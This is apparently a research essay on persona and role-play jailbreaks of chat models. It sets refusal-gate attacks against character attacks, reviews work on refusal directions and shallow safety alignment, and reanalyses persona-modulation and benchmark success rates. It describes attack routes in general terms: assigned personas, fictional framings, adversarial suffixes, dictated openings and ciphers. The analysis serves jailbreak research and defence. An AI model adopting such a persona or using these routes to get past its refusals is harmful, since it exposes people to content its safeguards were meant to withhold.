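# Role-play and persona jailbreaks: do they work through a model's character rather than its refusals?

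## Two routes to a harmful answer, and what a two-level account predicts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. Chat models such as Claude, Llama and Qwen refuse many requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons, and researchers have found many inputs that get around these refusals. Some are strings of near-gibberish produced by a computer search, and others dictate the opening words of the reply. Role-play and persona jailbreaks, many of which never mention refusing, instead assign the model a part, place the request inside a story, describe a personality for it to adopt, or show it a long series of dialogues in which another speaker answers everything.

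This difference in appearance may or may not reflect a difference in how the attacks work. A role-play prompt may change which character the model is voicing, and the new character may have no objection to the request. Or the role-play may change only how the request is presented, and every successful jailbreak may make the same change inside the model. If an attack works through the model's character, a developer who responds with more refusal training may be fixing the wrong part.

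### The Assistant and its refusals

A chat model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text that includes novels, news, code and forum threads. Predicting how a forum argument continues requires some model of the people arguing, so the network learns to write like many different people, real and fictional. The resulting base model will continue a villain's monologue as readily as a nurse's advice. In post-training, developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and adjust the network until the assistant's turns are helpful and harmless.

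*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pre-training. A persona, or character, is the speaker whose traits and manner the model's text expresses at a given moment. The Assistant is the helpful, harmless persona that post-training makes the default. It sometimes shows traits of the human characters it derives from. In one example from the paper, a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver to a customer in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

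Post-training also instils a refusal gate, the learned tendency to decline requests that the model recognises as harmful. The resulting refusals are worded very similarly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with a single stock phrase. A large part of the dispute is whether this gate is a separate mechanism or one of the Assistant's traits.

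### Directions, steering and the refusal direction

A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many properties of text correspond to directions in that space, and moving the point along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding property. To find such a direction, researchers commonly run the model on two sets of inputs that differ in the property, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Steering means adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs. If this changes the model's behaviour, the direction plays some causal role in that behaviour.

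Anthropic's *persona vectors* are directions of this sort for character traits, such as a tendency to flatter or make things up. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that measures how close a model is to its Assistant persona.

For refusal, the basic result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the point where the user's message has ended and the reply is about to begin:

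$$r = \text{mean}(\text{activations} \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{activations} \mid \text{harmless})$$

The vector *r* is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues extracted from each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing the direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction, the models also refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and described the information as potentially dangerous.

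Later work has shown that a single "refusal direction" is useful for controlling whether a model refuses but does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing ability or unclear questions. Steering with any of the 11 had a similar effect, with more refusals of harmful requests coming at the expense of more refusals of harmless ones. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can mediate refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse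 it.

### Attacks on the gate and attacks on the character

Suppose a bookshop's chat model has learned to decline when customers ask who the murderer is in a new detective novel. One customer numbers the suspects and allows only a single digit in reply. This format leaves no room for a polite refusal, so the model gives the digit, but it still behaves as the bookshop's assistant in every other way. This is a gate attack, which suppresses or bypasses refusal without changing the persona. Another customer asks the model to play a village gossip who has finished the book and keeps nothing to herself. The gossip names the murderer, and she would also describe the neighbours' quarrels if asked, because she is indiscreet about everything. This is a character attack, which changes the persona the model expresses and does not address refusal.

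*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined a laboratory counterpart to the single digit, namely how forcing a one-letter answer weakens refusal in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B without any role-play. The gibberish suffixes and dictated openings mentioned above are also gate attacks.

Real prompts usually combine the two routes. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) includes an example that names a character free of all restrictions and also forbids the model to apologise. When a prompt like that succeeds, researchers cannot tell which half was responsible without testing each one separately.

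The two labels classify attacks by what the attacker's text is meant to change. Their effects inside the model have to be tested separately. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with closely matched benign ones, both plain and wrapped in role-play. When the role-play succeeded, the internal difference between harmful and benign requests was still strong at the request itself, but the part of it associated with refusal had weakened at the point where the answer begins. A prompt that never mentions refusal can evidently still weaken the refusal signal, which complicates any clean split between gate and character.

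Ciphers fit the two-level scheme badly because they act on neither level. An attacker may encode the request, translate it into a language with little training data, or bury it in a programming exercise. This hides the request from whatever part of the model recognises harm, so nothing triggers the gate, and the attacker hasn't asked the model to adopt a persona. Measurements in *HARC* (2026), a paper on a defence, agree with this reading. It tracked a harm direction and a refusal direction under different attacks. Persona framing left the harm signal active and suppressed the refusal signal, while rewriting the request in other words did the reverse. Disguising the request as code suppressed both, as one would expect if the model never registered it as harmful. Classifying ciphers as gate attacks just because they involve no role-play would distort the evidence on transfer, where ciphers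 have served as the comparison group.

### What counts as a success

Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on the judge. The simplest judge is a list of stock phrases. A reply that contains an apology or a reminder that the speaker is an AI counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as a success. Arditi and colleagues used such a list for their refusal score. Because a list of phrases cannot detect whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful, they computed a separate safety score with Llama Guard 2, a model fine-tuned to detect harmful content.

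The gap between the two measures is large. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing evaluation methods significantly overstated the effectiveness of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. They attributed this to jailbreaks' unexpected tendency to make the model less capable when they get past safety training. The model no longer refuses, but its answer may be vague, wrong or irrelevant. Their evaluator scores how much useful information a reply gives in answer to the forbidden question. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, adopted it after finding that weaker judges often marked harmless replies as successful jailbreaks.

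Results also depend on sampling, because a model gives different replies to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues therefore drew ten replies to each prompt and measured the jailbreak's strength as their mean score and its success as their highest score. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. The attack would look much weaker to a reader who saw only the strength than to one who saw only the success.

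Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack is especially misleading for attacks through character. A model answering as a pirate or an oracle may write two paragraphs in character without giving any information. The same method can hide the benefit of a defence, because a model that returns to its Assistant persona and discusses the topic harmlessly may use none of the listed refusal phrases. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid both errors by labelling each reply as refusal, harmful compliance or other. Most studies have no third label, and they also differ in judge and threshold, so comparisons within a study are safer, and a rate of 60% in one study is not comparable with a rate of 40% in another.

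### The two-level account

According to the two-level account, a model's safe behaviour depends on a thin refusal gate and, separately, on the persona beneath it. This version of the account combines research on refusal with research on personas, and neither body of work contains the whole account.

Two studies suggest that refusal is thin, in different senses. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing a single direction from the model's activations, with little effect on its other abilities, which would be unlikely if refusal were part of everything the model does. Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. They took base models, which have had no safety training, and started their answers with the first few words of a refusal. This reduced the rate of harmful output on their test instructions from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for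 Llama-2-7B, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. Pre-training alone had taught these models to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing the first few tokens, and it appears to do so, since the chat models' next-token probabilities differed from those of their base models mainly at the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied chat models with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

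*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* offers a plausible reason for the shallowness. People who write example answers for training hardly ever write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever reaches the later positions where it could incur a penalty. The shallowness therefore comes from how developers usually train models, and they can change that. The paper reports gains from training on answers that begin badly and recover, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did at positions 20 to 100 of the answer.

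Qi and colleagues explain four kinds of attack this way: adversarial suffixes, supplied openings, unusual sampling settings and further fine-tuning. None of these attacks assigns the model a role.

Work on personas addresses the lower level. Marks and colleagues hold that most of an AI assistant's behaviour follows from the traits of the Assistant character, as the underlying network models it. They do not apply this to every jailbreak. They doubt that a string of gibberish in a message leads the network to model a more obliging Assistant. They treat such strings as exploiting bugs in the network, which keeps simulating the Assistant but does it badly, and they compare this to a character who behaves oddly because the story's author is drunk. Elsewhere they allow that post-training might add something like a content filter that all simulated text must pass through, whichever character is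 speaking. They also cite studies that found a small fraction of internal features, under 1% in one case, to be specific to post-trained models, and some of these features relate to refusal. Together, these remarks come close to a two-level picture in which pre-training supplies a cast of characters and a later addition blocks some of the output.

Results from Arditi and colleagues also hint that some caution survives when the gate is removed. They erased the refusal direction in Llama-2 7B and tested the model on a benchmark of 159 harmful behaviours. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the conversation), it gave harmful answers in 79.9% of cases. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, it did so in 22.6%. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal (79.2% with it, 74.8%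 without). One reading is that the guidelines reinforced a cautious Assistant that could refuse without the usual gate. Arditi and colleagues are more reserved, because their further tests suggested that the prompt's wording does not explain the gap by itself. Llama-2 may have other components of refusal that survive the removal.

The weak point of the two-level account is its claim that the two levels work separately. Marks and colleagues mostly describe refusal as something the Assistant prefers. If refusing is a trait of the Assistant, then a model that stops voicing the Assistant should stop refusing, and there is only one level. But one of their own observations counts against this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant turns, and the model changed the subject every time. At least for extreme harm, refusal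 in that model extends beyond the Assistant's turns. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, but a filter that works regardless of character would explain the result equally well.

### The one-mechanism account

The rival one-mechanism account uses neither level. It holds that all successful jailbreaks work by the same internal change, however different they look from outside. The proposed change is usually that the model represents the request as less harmful. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) summarises several studies in which jailbreaks often made the internal representation of harmful prompts resemble that of benign ones. On this view, a fictional frame, a string of gibberish and a persuasive cover story all have the same effect, and the role matters only because it makes the request seem less harmful.

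The account is simple, but it faces an objection. If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack can weaken one without the other, and both *HARC* and Chowdhury and colleagues report role-play that left the model's recognition of harm largely intact. Those findings fit poorly with the claim that role-play works by making requests look innocent. They are consistent with a revised account in which every attack ultimately weakens the refusal signal at the start of the answer. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also argue that recognising harm and refusing are separable, and cite earlier evidence that diverse jailbreaks share a geometric mechanism. The revised account and the two-level account may even agree about the final step and differ only over whether a change of character causes it.

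### A toy model

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what the two-level account commits one to. Suppose that before each answer the model lands on one of several characters, that each character passes through a gate, and that each has some chance of giving a harmful answer if the gate lets the request through. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,(1 - g_c)\,h_c$$

where *p(c)* is the probability of character *c*, *g* is the share of harmful requests that the gate stops when that character speaks, and *h* is the chance of a harmful answer if the model does not refuse. Take two characters, an Assistant with *h* = 0.30 and a permissive character with *h* = 0.90. In normal use the permissive one appears 1% of the time, and the gate stops 95% of harmful requests whoever is speaking.

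| Situation (all numbers invented) | p(permissive) | Gate, Assistant | Gate, permissive | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.01 | 95% | 95% | 1.5% |
| Gate removed | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 30.6% |
| Character shifted, gate unaffected | 0.90 | 95% | 95% | 4.2% |
| Character shifted, gate weak under the new character | 0.90 | 95% | 10% | 73% |
| Character shifted, request never trips the gate | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

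Replacing the Assistant almost completely with a character three times as willing to do harm raises the rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points, to 4.2%, because the gate still stops 19 requests in 20. Replacing it completely would raise the rate to at most 4.5%. A character attack on an openly harmful request can do well only if the gate depends on the character, as in the row where the gate stops just 10% of requests under the new character. Otherwise, the attacker needs a request that never trips the gate, such as one for slanted advice or cruel remarks, where the character's scruples were the only protection. For such requests, the change of character raises the rate from 30.6% to 84%.

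If a persona prompt often succeeds on requests that any safety-trained model would recognise as dangerous, that is evidence against a refusal gate that is strictly independent of the persona. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* provides some direct evidence of dependence. It found that a safety-minded persona raised refusals of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

The table also shows why the two-level account does not predict a higher overall success rate for either kind of attack. Removing the gate gives a success rate of 30.6%, while changing the character gives 4.2% or 73%, depending on the value of a single parameter. A study that finds role-play more or less effective than suffixes is therefore evidence about those prompts on those models, but says little about the account. The toy model is also crude in that it picks one persona at random, whereas a real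 model may well express a blend.

### Four predictions

If success rates cannot distinguish between the accounts, other features of the attacks might. Four predictions follow from the two-level account, and the literature states some more fully than others.

The distinctive prediction of a two-level account is that the harm from a character attack depends on the character adopted as well as the request, because traits come in bundles. Marks and colleagues use this premise to explain why models trained to write insecure code began to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general. A model voicing a swindler should therefore give advice on fraud more freely than advice on explosives, and should show a swindler's manner even when the question is innocent. A model voicing a saint should do little harm,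 although a saint may be as far from the Assistant as a swindler is. Under a gate attack, the harm should match the request, and the model should keep the Assistant's usual obliging tone. If a role is only a disguise, its moral traits should matter only so far as they improve the disguise. Lu and colleagues report a comparison of benign and malign roles that bears on this. The contrast with gate attacks is an inference from the premise about bundled traits, and these sources do not set it out.

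**The repair prediction** is that restoring the persona undoes character attacks, strengthening refusal undoes gate attacks, and each repair does less against the other kind of attack. In the toy model, with the gate gone, making the Assistant certain to appear lowers the rate only from 30.6% to 30%. In the case where a shift of character produced a rate of 73%, returning the permissive character to its normal 1% lowers the rate to 2.3%. Raising the Assistant's own gate from 95% to 99% in that case changes almost nothing, because the Assistant rarely appears. But if the extra training also restored a 95% gate under the permissive character, the rate would drop to 4.2%. The prediction therefore assumes that refusal learned in the Assistant's voice carries over poorly to other voices, which may not hold. On the one-mechanism account, a repair that makes the request look harmful again should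 help about equally against both kinds of attack. Lu and colleagues proposed and tested the claim that steering towards the Assistant protects against persona jailbreaks. The comparison of each repair against each kind of attack is derived from the two-level account.

**The transfer prediction** is that character attacks developed on one model should transfer more widely to other models than gate attacks do. Developers pre-train on overlapping text, so a description that evokes a ruthless mercenary in one model should evoke much the same figure in another. Each developer adds its own refusal training, so an exploit that depends on the details of that training should transfer less well. In a later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues report a closely related finding. Across 20 open-weight models, persona-style jailbreaks transferred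 far more often than cipher-based ones. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.

Their comparison group, however, is ciphers, which act on neither the gate nor the character. Their explanation would also apply to any fluent attack in ordinary prose, with or without a persona. The version of the prediction that uses gate attacks as the comparison is again an inference. A fair objection is that gates may be more alike than this reasoning assumes, since Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 of their models. The one-mechanism account predicts that transfer depends on the strength of the attack and the similarity of the two models, not on the kind of attack.

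**The persistence prediction** is that a change of character builds up with context and outlasts the turn that caused it. A network infers who is speaking from all the context so far, and each reply in character is further evidence for that speaker. If Qi and colleagues are right, the gate operates mainly in the opening tokens of each answer, so it resets with each answer. A suffix that opened it for one question should therefore have no effect on the next unless the attacker repeats it. The character half of the prediction is already in the literature, since Lu and colleagues studied drift away from the Assistant over conversations, but the expectation that gate attacks fade is derived from the two-level account.

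It is also the hardest of the four to test cleanly. Marks and colleagues point out that once an answer has begun compliantly, the network infers that the Assistant is probably complying and carries on. So a successful gate attack also leaves a compliant answer in the transcript, which serves as evidence in every later turn about who is speaking. A harmful second answer shows that the character persisted only if the first turn established the role without producing anything harmful.

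## The 2023 persona-modulation study and what its success rates measured

In November 2023, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues published *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They reported how often a persona prompt could draw harmful text from models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were then near the top of the public chatbot rankings. Persona modulation is their name for telling a model to behave as a specific personality, one willing to comply with harmful instructions. The models are now outdated, but people still cite the study's numbers, and Lu and colleagues reused its dataset in 2026. Its main result was a 185-fold rise in harmful answers from GPT-4. That rise probably has little to do with refusal, because of the questions the researchers asked.

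### How the study counted

The researchers listed 43 categories of content that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, from promoting racism to encouraging tax evasion. For each category they used one test question and 15 persona prompts, three for each of five personas. They ran each prompt with its question three times, for a total of 45 completions per category and 1,935 per model. For the baseline they asked each question 20 times with no persona, for a total of 860 completions per model. GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model, received the persona as a system prompt. Claude 2 did not support system prompts, so its persona went into the user's message.

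GPT-4 also judged the answers. It received the category and the model's answer, but not the question, and decided whether the answer contained any harmful content related to that category. This standard is easy to meet, since one bigoted remark counts as much as a page of harmful instructions.

| Model | Harmful without a persona | Harmful with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% (2 of 860) | 42.48% (822 of 1,935) |
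| Claude 2 | 1.40% (12 of 860) | 61.03% (1,181 of 1,935) |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% (2 of 860) | 35.92% (695 of 1,935) |

The percentages come from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them. One sentence in the paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the abstract and the category figures agree with the order in the table. The baseline had so few harmful answers that one more would change the ratio substantially. If GPT-4 had given three harmful baseline answers instead of two, its rise would have been about 122-fold rather than 185-fold. Claude 2 gave harmful answers most often under a persona but shows the smallest rise, about 44-fold, because it had twelve harmful baseline answers rather than two.

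To check the judge, the researchers labelled 300 completions by hand. Of the completions the judge flagged, 91% were harmful, but it flagged only 66% of the harmful ones. The researchers therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. If the same error rates held for GPT-4's answers, the true figure would be closer to 59% than 42%. A precision of 91% also implies that the judge wrongly flagged about eight of the sample's 180 harmless completions, or 4%. It flagged fewer than 1% of all baseline answers, so nearly all the false positives must have been answers in character. Perhaps the judge sometimes flagged answers for an unpleasant manner rather than harmful content.

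### Harmless questions and missing refusals

Shah and colleagues describe their test questions as ones the model would decline to answer by default. But their running example for the disinformation category asks how someone might spread their perspective widely. A marketing student could ask that, and it is hard to see why a chat model would decline.

The example is typical. The appendix gives the questions for 42 of the 43 categories (malware is missing), and none openly asks for anything harmful. Nineteen ask for the model's own thoughts, views or feelings. The closest to requests for criminal advice ask how people keep more of their income, gain an advantage in the stock market or get ahead in their studies, and each can be answered with honest methods.

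| Category | What the test question asks about | Harmful answers under a persona, mean of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | The model's views on different cultures | 96.3% |
| Disinformation campaigns | How to spread one's perspective widely | 83.0% |
| Sexism | The roles of men and women in society | 80.7% |
| Human trafficking | How people move across borders | 63.7% |
| Genocide | Population control methods | 28.1% |
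| Theft | The redistribution of wealth | 3.0% |
| Revenge porn | Relationships and privacy | 2.2% |
| Cannibalism | Unconventional dietary habits | 0.0% |

The researchers acknowledge part of this. They cite the genocide question as one that drifted from its category, and they explain that GPT-4 wrote the questions and that its safeguards prevented very explicit ones. They do not say how this affects the baseline.

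The paper counts both refusals and polite, harmless answers as "not harmful" and does not report how many baseline answers were refusals, so the 185-fold rise in harmful answers does not show that refusal became 185 times weaker. If GPT-4 answers the question about men and women with an even-handed paragraph, it hasn't refused. In that case, the 0.23% baseline measures how often the Assistant gives a bigoted answer to a civil question, and the 42.5% measures how often an assigned character does. This matches the case in the previous section's toy model where the request never trips the gate and the Assistant's own chance of a harmful answer is close to zero.

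Refusal may still have played a part earlier, when the model took on the persona. Shah and colleagues report that leading models generally declined to assume such personas, which is why the persona prompts took effort to design. An instruction to act as a propagandist who advocates misinformation is already a harmful request, however mild the question after it, so the attack may have had to get past the model's refusals before the model accepted the role. But the study did not test the bare instruction to adopt the persona or count how often models declined it. The researchers also withheld their full prompts as a precaution against misuse, so readers cannot tell whether those prompts forbade refusal as well as assigning a role. If they did, the study measured the combined effect of suppressing refusals and changing the model's character.

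The abstract also mentions instructions for making methamphetamine, building a bomb and laundering money. These come from a separate, semi-automated variant, in which a person adjusted the prompts and could continue the conversation. They are evidence that in 2023 a persona, with human help, could get a model to produce openly dangerous material. The paper presents them as examples and gives no success rate for them, so the 42.5% figure does not measure how often GPT-4 explained how to build bombs.

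To measure the effect on refusal, the researchers would have needed to give each model openly harmful requests with and without the persona, and to count refusals separately. The 2026 MLCommons benchmark, discussed below, supplies openly harmful requests.

### Whether the harm followed the character

The mild questions weaken the study as a test of refusal, but they help test the signature prediction that the harm follows the character adopted. When the question stays the same and contains no harm, any harm in the answer has to come from the persona prompt. In one published answer, Vicuna, speaking as a disreputable industrialist, is asked how it feels about children contributing to the workforce and describes them as an untapped source of cheap labour. Claude 2, asked about physical appearance, answers as a vain young person who cannot bear to look at ugly people. A gate attack on either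 question should have changed nothing, because there was no refusal to remove. The study's best-supported finding is that these models readily expressed the attitudes of a character they had been told to play.

The study cannot test the prediction's premise that traits come in bundles, because the researchers tried each persona only on the question for its own category. For example, they did not ask the industrialist about religion or the propagandist about women. They also tested no kindly personas, so the results do not separate the effect of a bad character from the effect of any character.

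Whether the harm lies in opinions doesn't explain why the rates of harmful answers differ between categories. The 19 questions that ask for the model's views average 47%, and the other 23 published questions average 48%. Some of the highest rates are in categories where the harm can lie in the speaker's opinions, including xenophobia (96.3%), child labour (85.9%) and sexism (80.7%). Theft, revenge porn and sexually explicit content, where the harm lies more in an act or its product, are all at 3% or less. But insider trading (71.1%) and tax evasion (67.4%) also rank near the top, even though their published answers consist of methods, and cyberbullying (28.9%) and harassment (25.9%) rank much lower.

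At least for the lowest-scoring categories, I would put more weight on the possibility that some questions were so loosely related to their category that even a vicious character might not bring it up. A model can answer the question about relationships and privacy with contempt for a partner's boundaries and not mention intimate images. The judge looked only for harm related to the named category. A score of zero for cannibalism might therefore mean that the models refused, or that they talked about eating insects. Each category had a single question, so all 135 answers in it depend on that question's wording.

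The same 15 prompts and the same question about power in social situations produced harmful answers in 75.6% of cases on Claude 2, 2.2% on GPT-4 and none on Vicuna. For the terrorism category, the rates were 73.3%, 8.9% and 8.9%. The character description alone evidently does not determine how often a model answers harmfully. Some models may have declined the role and others may have played it more gently, but a yes-or-no rating cannot distinguish the two.

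### The comparison with optimised suffixes

Shah and colleagues compare their results with a well-known gate attack from the same year. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues optimised gibberish suffixes on Vicuna models and found that the suffixes also worked on other models. Shah and colleagues cite that attack's best success rates as 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 42.5% and 61.0% for their own persona prompts.

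The two attacks look equally strong on GPT-4, but on Claude 2 the persona attack looks 29 times as strong. Shah and colleagues conclude that Claude 2 was not especially robust and that their attacks may be more powerful. They also see support for Zou and colleagues' earlier explanation that the suffixes carried over to GPT-4 because Vicuna's training data came from GPT-3.5, a related model.

However, the requests were of different kinds. Zou and colleagues used openly harmful instructions and counted a success when the model attempted to carry them out. A model that refused every such instruction but would voice a bigot on request could score 2% on their test and 61% on the persona test, with no difference in the power of the two attacks. The two-level account even leads one to expect models like that, with a strong gate and a pliable character. The comparison cannot show that Claude 2 was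 one, because nobody ran the persona prompts on the suffix study's requests or the suffixes on the persona study's questions. (On the latter the suffixes would have had nothing to do.)

The GPT-4 figures are similar but also hard to compare. The 46.9% is the success rate of the best suffix attack, while the 42.5% is an average over all the persona prompts. Shah and colleagues also developed their method on GPT-4, whereas the suffixes were developed on another model and then transferred to GPT-4. Measuring how well each kind of attack transfers between models would require studies that use the same requests and the same judge.

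### Role-play success rates in 2025 and 2026

No developer of the leading commercial models of 2026 reports a separate figure for role-play. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) and its tests with adaptive attackers by the number of attempts allowed, rather than by technique. Elsewhere OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no figure for role-play. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sorts its tests of harmful requests into single-turn and multi-turn, and has further sections on topics such as child safety but none on role-play.

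In an independent evaluation, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, on 264 plainly hazardous requests. They chose requests that most models in a preliminary panel had answered safely but at least two had not. Each request went to the models both directly and inside a jailbreak. Attacks in the category "Role-Play and Templates" had the highest mean rate of unsafe answers, 35.7%, compared with 18.65% across all attacks and 11.08% without any attack. Encodings, direct orders to override the rules, and small alterations of the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

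On requests that models usually handle safely, the rise is about threefold. This is a much better guide to how role-play affects safeguards than the 185-fold rise in the 2023 study, although the models and judges differ too much to compare the two figures directly.

The 35.7% figure has its own weaknesses. The category combines role-play with fixed templates, and the benchmark's eleven reported attacks average fewer than two per category, so one unusually good template could account for much of the figure. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret and don't publish each model's results by category. Those results would be useful because three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The automated judge is also poor. In calibration, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. If it had done so throughout the benchmark, no category could have scored below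 37.9%, but all of them did. The calibration answers must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the 35.7%.

Two other studies do separate role-play from other techniques, in narrower settings. *SHAPE* (2026) examined the safety of models used as tutors, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini 2.5 series. It found role-play generally more effective than the four alternatives tested, although psychological pressure was a substantial threat to several models. These results may not predict how models handle requests for weapons or malware. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming contest in which people tried to break models by hand. Impersonation and fiction made up 51% of the attacks (696 dialogues). Their success rate fell between the lowest for any family of techniques, 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation,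 and the highest, 17.2% for data poisoning.

The lowest figures come from recent Claude models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. One group of attacks applied six fixed disguises to 7,826 harmful requests. One of the six was an older kind of role-play template that tells the model to play a character without rules. Across all six, the attacks succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Franco does not report the role-play template's rate separately, but it could be at most 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, which would require every confirmed success to have come from that template.

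Persuasive rewording succeeded more often, at 3.00% on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. A different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. Role-play is one of the strategies in this group, alongside appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. In the framings that Franco describes as effective against Fable 5.1, the request comes from a researcher studying coercion, a compliance team modelling fraud or a novelist working on a violent scene. The user plays the role in these framings, and the model can remain the Assistant while it helps.

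## Role-play and fiction: becoming a character or writing one

An attack can also give the role to the model instead of the user. There are several ways to do this, and people often lump them together. Suppose a user wants to know how to mark a deck of cards. He can tell the model to be a card sharp and then ask. He can request a short story in which a card sharp teaches his nephew to mark cards. Or he can open a game in which the developer has already cast the model as a crooked dealer, and ask the dealer.

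The card sharp may say the same words in all three cases, but the Assistant's position differs. In the story, the user asks the Assistant to write, and if it remains the author, it can have the lesson happen without describing it. Under a direct assignment, the card sharp may replace the Assistant, or the Assistant may be playing him. In the game, the developer set up the dealer character before the user arrived, through standing instructions and sometimes further training, so the Assistant may never have been the default.

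A role-play jailbreak counts as a successful character attack only if the character replaces the Assistant. If the Assistant is still the author of a story that gives away a harmful method, the jailbreak is a gate attack, meaning that it got past the model's refusals.

### Is anyone behind the character?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the best-known account of dialogue models as role-players. They distinguish the simulator, which is the network plus the procedure that draws one token after another, from the characters it produces. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. It also doesn't commit to one character, since many characters fit the text so far and each new token rules some of them out. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. If the model claims to have thought of an object and the user regenerates its final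 answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well.

On this view, a jailbreak changes the role the model is playing. The developer's description of the intended role is short, and the user's messages extend or overwrite it. Shanahan and colleagues deny that this reveals the model's true voice, because they consider a dialogue agent to be "role-play all the way down".

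If so, the Assistant is just one more character, and the simulator plays the card sharp directly. But an author can be a character too. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a story requires modeling its implicit author as well as the people in it. A request for a story may therefore lead the model to simulate both the Assistant and a card sharp whose lines the Assistant writes.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and warned that fine-tuning might break down the distinction between simulator and character. There is some evidence that training does spread the Assistant's preferences into text the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user turn in which the user was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote the outcome that led to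 the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the Assistant's preferences can affect a coin toss narrated by the user, they can plausibly affect a story too.

The Assistant persona's presence during role-play doesn't guarantee safety. Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that one persona plays another, like an actor. A faithful actor sets his own goals aside while in character, and an unfaithful one lets them distort the part. Their main concern is the unfaithful actor, who could pursue hidden aims. With jailbreaks, the concern is the faithful actor, because a faithful Assistant playing a card sharp reveals the cheating method as readily as if the Assistant were gone. The Assistant offers protection only if it alters the part when the request turns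 harmful.

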